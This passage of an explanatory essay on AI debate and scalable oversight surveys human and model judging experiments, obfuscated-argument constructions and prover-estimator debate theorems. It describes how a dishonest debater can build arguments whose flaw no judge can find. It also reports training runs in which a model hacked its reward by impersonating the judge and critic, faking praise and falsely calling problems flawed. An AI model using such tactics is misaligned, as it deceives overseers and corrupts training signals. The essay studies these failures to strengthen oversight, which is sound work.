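In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may reject up to that fraction of questions and replace the human answers with any answers he chooses. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular set of answers of that size, so it also holds despite the real errors. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

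Alice would still win the caffeine review of 1,000 studies with ε = 1% if the average effect is well above the threshold, because no ten wrong judgements could change the result. In the 2,000-clause contract, ε = 0.1% lets Bob reverse two answers, and he needs only one, so he would defeat every contract, including perfect ones. The rule therefore protects against human error by excluding arguments that one wrong answer would overturn.

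The fraction ε is also undefined until someone specifies which questions count. One choice is to count the questions that people normally receive. But if there are 10 million of these, Bob can reject 10,000 of them at ε = 0.1%, more than enough to cover every question about one contract. And even if people are rarely wrong about normal questions, trained debaters may steer towards strange ones on which people are often wrong. The other choice is to count the questions that come up in trained debates. Developers can observe these, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

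In practice, Bob would also have to fix his list of rejected questions in advance, and the list would be far too long to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it, for each question, whether it rejects the answer. The verifier resets the copy each time and tests it on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would still have to anticipate a great deal before the debate began, and the post doesn't solve this problem. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the players have limited computing power.

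A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One reply suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of expert teams who have more time. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This second method would set ε without measuring the real rate of human error.

In its agenda, UK AISI also looks for remedies on the human side, asking whether developers should give confident raters more weight, pool several raters' answers, let raters discuss a case first or give them more time.

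### How well people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested several of these ideas in experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Because participants read the whole debate, the experiments did not test the single-step protocols.

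In the main condition, 92 people each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In a comparison called consultancy, 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was as likely to be false as true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Hearing from an opponent evidently helped people correct themselves.

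The final accuracy is still low, since 53 correct answers out of 92 are not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group started below 50%, partly because the team made the false statements plausible and balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges who began with a false belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after the debate. If such verdicts set the rewards in training, many rewards would go to the wrong side.

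Combining judges helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues grouped the individual answers into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the case in small groups did not help, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. More confident judges were right more often. Across the main condition and the discussion groups, 61% of judges were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. A developer who used only these confident verdicts would have to discard almost three quarters of the total.

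Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models from 2024 and 2025, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (possibly by chance), and fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. In other tests, the team told models to start from a true or false general belief. Accuracy then rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and hardly changed for GPT-5.2.

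Most of the larger models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate. People gained more from it, but they were not the better judges, as the paper's title could suggest. The models had probably learned the facts in training, and Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, was right 96% of the time after the debate. We can therefore learn little from these questions about how a model would judge something it doesn't already know. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judges could not see the story the questions were about, and human judges did better than the models of the time in every format.

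### When a critic helps a model judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a model judge benefits from hearing a critic. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The researchers used computer tests and known answers to establish which solutions were correct.

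They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict combines the share of the judge's uses of it that are right with the share of the solutions deserving it that the judge finds. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five model pairings. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

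| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +7 or +14 points, depending on the judge's instructions | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | logic | +16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | programming | no clear change | 82%, 31% |
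| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | programming | no clear change | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two requirements. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to treat the critic's words as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critics were about as good as the judges alone, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because these pairings met neither requirement, the experiment can't show how much each one matters, and five pairings is a small sample. In a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team says more simply that the judge needs a minimum level of ability, but the paper finds that the judge's ability to solve the tasks does not predict which pairings benefit.

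Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This is valuable in training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding a round of rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second defender did not match the effect of debate.

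The judges that benefited scored within three points of their critic. A judge that follows its critic this closely also misses the mistakes its critic misses. Unlike the verifier in the theory, a model that reads the whole exchange can skip the check, and two of these five judges often did.

### Putting a model in the raters' place

Using a model as the judge would remove most of the cost of large polls. If each answer costs a tenth of a cent, 20 million answers cost $20,000, and having the model output its probability directly might cost much less. But repeated answers from one model measure only how that model answers. If 75% of people would call a study flawed and the model gives that answer 80% of the time, an Alice who correctly predicts people loses the poll, and training teaches her to predict the model.

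The Lipschitz condition limits how much the model's errors can change the result. If the model's probabilities are within δ of people's on every question, then replacing people with the model changes the probability that M outputs yes by less than Kδ. With K = 1 and δ = 0.05, a probability of 0.70 stays above 0.65. With K = 10, the same error could reverse the result. So a task with a small K can tolerate a moderately inaccurate judge, but only if the error is small on every question that Alice can bring about. Measuring the average error on ordinary questions isn't enough to establish this.

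Polling several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from enlarging panels of models from three to seven. Discussing the case improved panels of different models but not panels of identical ones. However, the models in the mixed panels had also been instructed to adopt different personalities, so the cause is uncertain.

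A weaker judge is also easier to exploit once training begins, as Kenton and colleagues found when they deliberately weakened theirs. Before using a model judge, a developer could at least use tasks with known answers to test the two requirements that Elasky and colleagues identified. During training, the developer could also send some of the disputed steps to people and compare their answers with the model's. The sample should come from the current players' disputes, which may look nothing like the questions the developer first used to test the judge. Even then, 500 comparisons would miss a kind of question that makes up one dispute in 1,000 about 61% of the time. If the model misjudges that kind of question, Alice gets more reward by making it common, so the developer would have to keep sampling as training continues.

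## Arguments too long to write out in full

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out every step of her work, which can take far more computation than solving the problem.

In the earlier software example, the dispute about Alice's pull request came down to which version of a library was in use. Alice could document every line of the change in advance and explain why each is correct. But a line that calls a library is correct only if the library behaves as she expects, so she would also have to document the library and any other code it calls. Suppose her change has ten functions, each function depends on ten lines, each line on ten library calls, and each call on ten facts that a person can check. Full documentation would have to cover 10,000 facts, though the dispute concerns only one of them. If Alice instead lists the ten functions, and then at each level lists only the ten items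 under the one Bob disputes, she writes four lists of ten, or 40 items.

The gap can be much wider when a model relies on a quick rule it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people could check might then be as long as the training data.

### Expanding only the disputed branch

In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims that together support it. Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim a person can judge. Halving works the same way, except that Bob finds the faulty half by rerunning the whole computation. He can't do this in recursive debate because the full argument is too long for anyone to write out, so he has to recognise a false subclaim from what he already knows.

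The saving is large even with two levels. Suppose a model solves a task in T steps, and writing each step in a form people can check takes T smaller steps. The full transcript then has T² steps. If Alice writes out her T steps and expands only the one that Bob disputes, she writes only 2T steps. For T = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million.

This works for the pull request because Bob knows how the library behaves. The essay represents such knowledge with a second oracle that answers yes, no or "I don't know". If this oracle answers "I don't know" to every question in Alice's transcript, she can fill in the answers herself and get exactly one wrong without knowing which. Bob may know from other evidence that her conclusion is false, but to find the wrong answer he has to expand all T steps, which brings the total work back to T².

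Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both players can tell that it contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it.

### A number with hidden factors

Factoring gives a clear example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that was made by multiplying two large primes and published as a factoring challenge. Computers can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but there is no known efficient way for ordinary computers to find its factors. A dishonest Alice can use this difference:

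1. Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor below its square root, which has 309 digits.
2. She divides the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.
3. Bob runs the primality test. It shows that the number is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false.
4. The test doesn't reveal the factor, so Bob has to guess the interval. Nine times out of ten he picks one without a factor, and Alice can then win by telling the truth.
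5. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that interval into ten, and he has to guess again.

Bob needs about 308 correct guesses in a row. Alice doesn't know the factors either, and she made up the argument with almost no computation.

Bob might ask the judge to trust the primality test instead. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider an honest player who presents a proof that the test works. The dishonest player can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. Every step of an honest argument will look correct to the judge, but so will almost every step of a dishonest one. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, she can win with an obfuscated argument. But if Bob can win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

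Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to defeat debate, because an honest player could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than finding a factor. They worry more about arguments where the judge has no such clue.

A dishonest player can also spread an error out. Barnes and colleagues describe two players who can count the items in small ranges exactly but can only estimate the count in large ones. The dishonest player overstates the count for a large range by 8 and splits the excess about evenly between its two halves. The other player's estimates are too rough to show which half is further off, so he chooses one at random. After several rounds of this, the remaining excess is usually less than one item, and the count for the range in dispute is probably correct.

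*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one possible remedy, which is to let Bob challenge Alice with similar subproblems that he has built from answers he already knows. For instance, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask Alice which interval contains the smaller one. If she can't tell, she has no good reason to be sure about RSA-2048. The essay reports that this idea works for some problems and fails for others.

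### Physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020

Barnes and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. The debaters understood the puzzles well, but the judges found them confusing. In each round, each side supported its position with two to four claims, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

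One puzzle was about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument might have convinced the judge, but the judge would then have been comparing two whole arguments instead of settling one small claim.

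By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Their recipe starts from a false claim F. The dishonest player picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The player then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them.

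In Barnes and Christiano's diagrams of dishonest physics arguments, nothing in the early splits showed which half contained the flaw, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every claim. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

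They had no solution, and concluded that debate could be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it is so robust that it fails only if it contains many errors. A commenter suggested having both players write out their full arguments first. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

### Bob gives probabilities

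Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and others developed, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
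3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The verifier randomly draws a yes or no for each subclaim, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether these answers support the main claim.
5. Alice picks one subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When the claim is small enough, Alice says once more in which direction Bob errs, and a person judges the claim.

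Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and let k count down from d at the first split to 0 at the human judgement. Alice's reward in round k is

ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier estimate, and a is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the splitting rounds, v is 1 if the drawn answers support the claim and 0 otherwise. In the last round, it is the person's answer. Alice also receives ρ^(−(d+1)) at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers. The number ρ describes how much the argument can amplify errors. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the rewards have these weights:

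| Stage | What the verifier compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice's answer and a draw from Bob's first estimate | 1/256 |
| First split | Bob's first estimate and his estimates for the subclaims | 1/64 |
| Second split | His estimate for the chosen subclaim and his estimates for its parts | 1/16 |
| Third split | The same, one level further down | 1/4 |
| Human judgement | Bob's last estimate and the person's answer | 1 |

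In the factoring example, Bob is sure that RSA-2048 is not prime, but neither he nor Alice knows where the factor is. He gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero.

Bob's estimates must also be consistent with each other. If he gave each of the ten claims an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten are true, which contradicts his certainty that one is false. He therefore gives the first claim a 9/10 chance of being true, the second an 8/9 chance if the first is true, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth if the first nine are true. The verifier's draw then always contains exactly one false claim, which matches his first estimate.

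### Why Bob can't profit from doubting the truth

Bob could also misuse probabilities to attack a correct answer by expressing a little unjustified doubt about many subclaims. How much this can achieve depends on how stable the argument is. A split is ρ-stable if, when Bob's overall probability for each subclaim differs from the truth by at most ε, these errors can make the main claim wrong with probability at most ρε.

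Suppose that 20 studies support the claim that a drug works, and the claim fails only if at least five of them are wrong. If Bob gives each study at most an ε chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 20ε. The probability that five or more are wrong is therefore at most 20ε/5 = 4ε, so ρ = 4. A claim that depends on all four of its subclaims also has ρ = 4.

Now suppose that the drug works and Alice says so, but Bob gives this a probability of only 40%. Because his estimate is 60 percentage points short of certainty, Alice loses 0.6/256 on average at the start. She says his estimate is too low and lists the studies. If Bob then gives honest estimates for the studies, those estimates imply that the drug works, and Alice gains 0.6/64, four times what she lost.

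To avoid this loss, Bob has to give estimates for the studies that leave the conclusion 60% doubtful. By stability, he must then doubt at least one study by 15 points or more. Alice picks that study and calls the estimate too low. The error is a quarter as large, but the next reward has four times the weight, so Bob stands to lose just as much. After three splits, he can reduce his error to 0.6/64, or about one percentage point. The person then confirms the claim, and Alice still gains 0.6/64. Since postponing the loss doesn't reduce it, Bob does best by agreeing at the start, in which case Alice receives 1/256.

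Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim she introduces, because otherwise she couldn't tell which of Bob's estimates was furthest from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument provable if the model can answer all of its subclaims.

### Why a false answer earns almost nothing

When Alice's answer is false, Bob may be unable to find the true answers to her subclaims. The soundness proof shows that he only needs estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the true answers. If she could predict on average whether his estimates were too high or too low, he could use her prediction to correct them.

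The proof builds Bob's estimates by repeating this correction. The estimates start with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Each round finds a way of using Alice's strategy that would reveal an average difference between the estimates and the truth, then adjusts the estimates to reduce that difference. This method of adjustment is called online gradient descent, and a known result limits the number of rounds it needs before every remaining difference is small. After that, Alice's statements about Bob's errors earn her almost nothing.

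Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and that his computation is limited relative to Alice's, so training has to find him another way. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. There are 16 combinations for four subclaims and about a million for twenty studies.

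The proof lets Bob consult Alice's strategy, so she can't hide from him where the flaw is. Discussing the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explained that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger or a very different model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

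### The theorems and the correction of 2026

Theorem 6.1 combines the two results. In the version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the original theorem, they are:

- **Completeness.** If the argument is provable and every split is ρ-stable, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computation Bob uses.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob with limited extra computation keeps her average reward at or below c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

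With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn 1/256 per game. One who is right 90% of the time can be limited to about 0.9/256, so the last ten percentage points of accuracy add only about 1/2,560 per game.

Theorem 6.2 assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen error level, if provability and stability almost always hold and neither player could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the largest allowed gain is 1/25,600.

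The original theorem gave a stronger guarantee of about 1/n for an honest Alice on a question of n bits, even if a full argument took n³ steps. But it required errors to shrink at every split. If all of Bob's estimates were within ε of the truth, the conclusion had to be within ε/2. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 summary gives the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim.

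That condition covered only errors that stay small whatever the answers to the other subclaims are. But because Bob's estimates may depend on one another, he can make his errors coincide. He might say that the first study has a 1% chance of being wrong and that if it is wrong, so are all the others. Each study then has a 99% chance of being right, yet the conclusion also has a 1% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. The corrected definition allows for this, so ρ can't be below 1 for any split whose subclaims matter.

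The new condition also covers arguments that the old one excluded. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes pointed out that the original definition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be right. Such arguments now qualify, but with a much smaller reward. If Alice repeatedly halves a list of T steps that must all hold, each split has ρ = 2 and there are log T splits. The guaranteed reward is

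1/2^(log T + 1) = 1/(2T).

For a 1,000-bit question and a billion-step argument, the original theorem guaranteed about 1/1,000 if its condition held. The corrected theorem guarantees about 1/2,000,000,000 if every step must hold.

### Learning from a very small reward

Alice's reward in a single game can be anywhere from about −1 to 1, so chance can easily hide such a small average. Suppose the reward typically varies by 0.5 from game to game. The last column below gives the number of games needed for the random error in the average to fall to the size of the guaranteed reward. Detecting the reward reliably would take several times as many games.

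| Argument | Smallest claims | ρ | d | Guaranteed reward | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 subclaims per split, fails if five are wrong | 8,000 | 4 | 3 | 1/256 | about 16,000 |
| 20 subclaims per split, all must hold | 8,000 | 20 | 3 | 1/160,000 | 6.4 billion |
| Repeated halving, all steps must hold | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | about a million |
| Repeated halving, all steps must hold | 1,048,576 | 2 | 20 | 1/2,097,152 | about 1.1 trillion |

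Multiplying all the rewards by a large number wouldn't help, because the noise would grow too. Games between two good players may be much less noisy than this, since Alice gains and loses little when Bob's estimates are accurate, but neither player is good early in training.

Human mistakes matter more as well. In the strategy used for the proof, Alice always says that Bob's estimate of a true claim is too low. If Bob gives the last claim a probability of 100% and the person wrongly rejects it, Alice loses one point, as much as she earns in 256 honest games. An error rate of 1 in 256 in the last round could therefore cancel her guaranteed reward. She could avoid some of these losses by saying "about right" when Bob's estimate is close.

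For these arguments, the guaranteed reward is no larger than the chance of finding a flaw by random search. If only one of T steps is wrong, a Bob who picks subclaims at random reaches it with probability 1/T, while the guaranteed reward is 1/(2T). If the drug conclusion in the first row is false, at least five of the 20 subclaims must be false at every level, so a random path ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/64. The corrected theorem doesn't overcome the limit that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, but it does change the reward for obfuscated arguments. With random search, an obfuscated argument wins almost every game, nearly as often as an honest one. In prover-estimator debate, it earns about zero, while an honest, stable argument earns more than zero.

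The theorems give worst-case guarantees, so trained models could do better. The one small test so far found no sign of learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights to debate answers to questions about long texts, with stronger language models judging the final claims. Alice's average reward stayed near zero or below, and her behaviour hardly changed. In the run with the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed close to 50%.

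Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, though they don't consider the protocol refuted. Small models, shallow debates and unreliable judges could also explain the result. Guan and Hou trained Bob to match the judges' answers instead of giving him the negative of Alice's reward, and they included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test how well the protocol handles obfuscation. It does show that the players first need basic skill at splitting claims and estimating probabilities.

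### True answers that lose their reward

Alice also earns almost nothing for some correct answers. This happens when one weak point among very many would overturn the argument. For the contract with 2,000 clauses, halving takes 11 rounds, so an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096. It also happens when Alice knows the answer but not whether the subclaims that people would need to check are true, as may be the case for an expert who recognises the right answer from long experience.

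Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the soundness result needs neither stability nor provability. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain. They also consider an argument inherently unreliable if it depends on tiny changes in probability, and compare the stability requirement to medical researchers leaving out one study at a time to check whether their conclusion holds. After training, a developer who measures Alice's average reward over enough games knows not to rely on her answers if the average stays below the guaranteed level.

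In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested making arguments stable by basing each human judgement on a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Under the corrected definition, this doesn't help with the contract. As with majority votes in single-prover proofs, overturning a bare majority for one clause is enough to change the result. With 101 pieces of evidence per clause, all presented in one split, ρ even rises from 2,000 to about 3,960, because Bob can divide his doubt among all the clauses.

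Barnes praised the paper's technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the hard part was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She also became less sure how common such examples are. Her recipe may not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have used independent lines of evidence more.

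She would like a protocol to recognise when the players could easily find a flaw if there were one. The players understand mathematics well enough to see quickly whether a lemma proposed in the proof that the primality test works is right. They have no similar understanding to help them find which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob's failure to find a flaw is therefore good evidence for the proof but almost no evidence for Alice's claim about the intervals, and prover-estimator debate gives him no way to show the judge this difference.

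## What training runs have found

Guan and Hou's small models did not learn to play prover-estimator debate, but other models have learned simpler games, in which a judge model reads the whole exchange.

### From pixels to short stories

In the first debate experiment, the 2018 game with handwritten digits, the researchers trained only the judge. The players chose each pixel to reveal using a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations. The results therefore show how much nearly perfect players can help a weak judge, but not what players learn in training.

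The researchers tried one version in which both players commit to a digit and another in which the liar names none and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

| Pixels the judge saw | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar commits to a digit | Honest player's wins if the liar does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

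With four pixels, most of the benefit disappears if the liar can change its answer during the game. Cross-examination guards against this by fixing Alice's transcript before Bob chooses a step.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the players themselves to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One player had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each player gave an opening speech and one reply.

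The players were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. During self-play, the model wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that player's answer. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

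After self-play, the model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions was four percentage points higher when the trained models debated, a small but statistically significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone adviser to persuade the judge. The adviser became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

They then compared four ways of informing the judge, averaging its accuracy over different stages of training:

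| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who defended the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two advisers for opposite answers, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| The same two advisers, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which the players could answer each other | 77% |

Most of the difference between 68% and 77% comes from seeing the evidence for both answers. Letting the debaters reply to each other had little effect on accuracy, since verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech. After self-play training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the trained adviser quoted fewer and mostly repeated itself.

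The experiment shows that competition can encourage players to present evidence. It is a weak test of whether Bob can expose an error in Alice's reasoning, as the theory requires. The rules also assigned the answers, so training could improve only the debates.

### Debate on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let Alice choose her own answer and measured whether her answers improved. They used problems similar to those of the AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, and kept half for validation. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The players' model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

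In the debate runs, the judge read Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and its eight votes set the rewards r and 1 − r. In the baseline runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution. A third kind of run replaced the judge with an automatic check against the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit. The debate and baseline runs used the known answers only to measure progress.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
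|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Check against the known answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate beat the baseline by 2.11 percentage points, and the known answers beat it by 4.67. Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, it would have closed only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

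Comparing peaks also favours the baseline, because its accuracy fell with further training while debate's stayed near its highest level. A developer needs the right answers to measure accuracy and stop at the peak. For tasks without known answers, the two points therefore understate the value of a method that holds its accuracy.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and the team cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable.

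### How Alice fooled a lone judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

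MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.58. If Alice then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts all 75 right solutions and 23 wrong ones, her win rate rises from 80% to 98%, but the MCC falls to 0.25. In the baseline runs, reward likewise rose while MCC fell.

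Alice's main trick was writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who took no part in the baseline. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and said some problems were flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon, counting the case where nothing remains. Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be on the pile, so she answered 2⁷ = 128.

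But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may not arrive until the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places among them or already be typed, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 combinations of remaining letters gives 704. Alice's solution included an imaginary Bob who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, followed by "Easy win." The real judge repeated her argument and voted for her.

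Such tricks carry over easily from one problem to another. When the judge supplied the reward, Alice's reward on new problems stayed close to her reward on the training problems. When the reward was based on known answers, the gap was much larger. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Alice can exploit the same weaknesses in the judge on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable problems in the training data could then affect the model's behaviour on many others.

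### What Bob changed

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the impersonation trick. She still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

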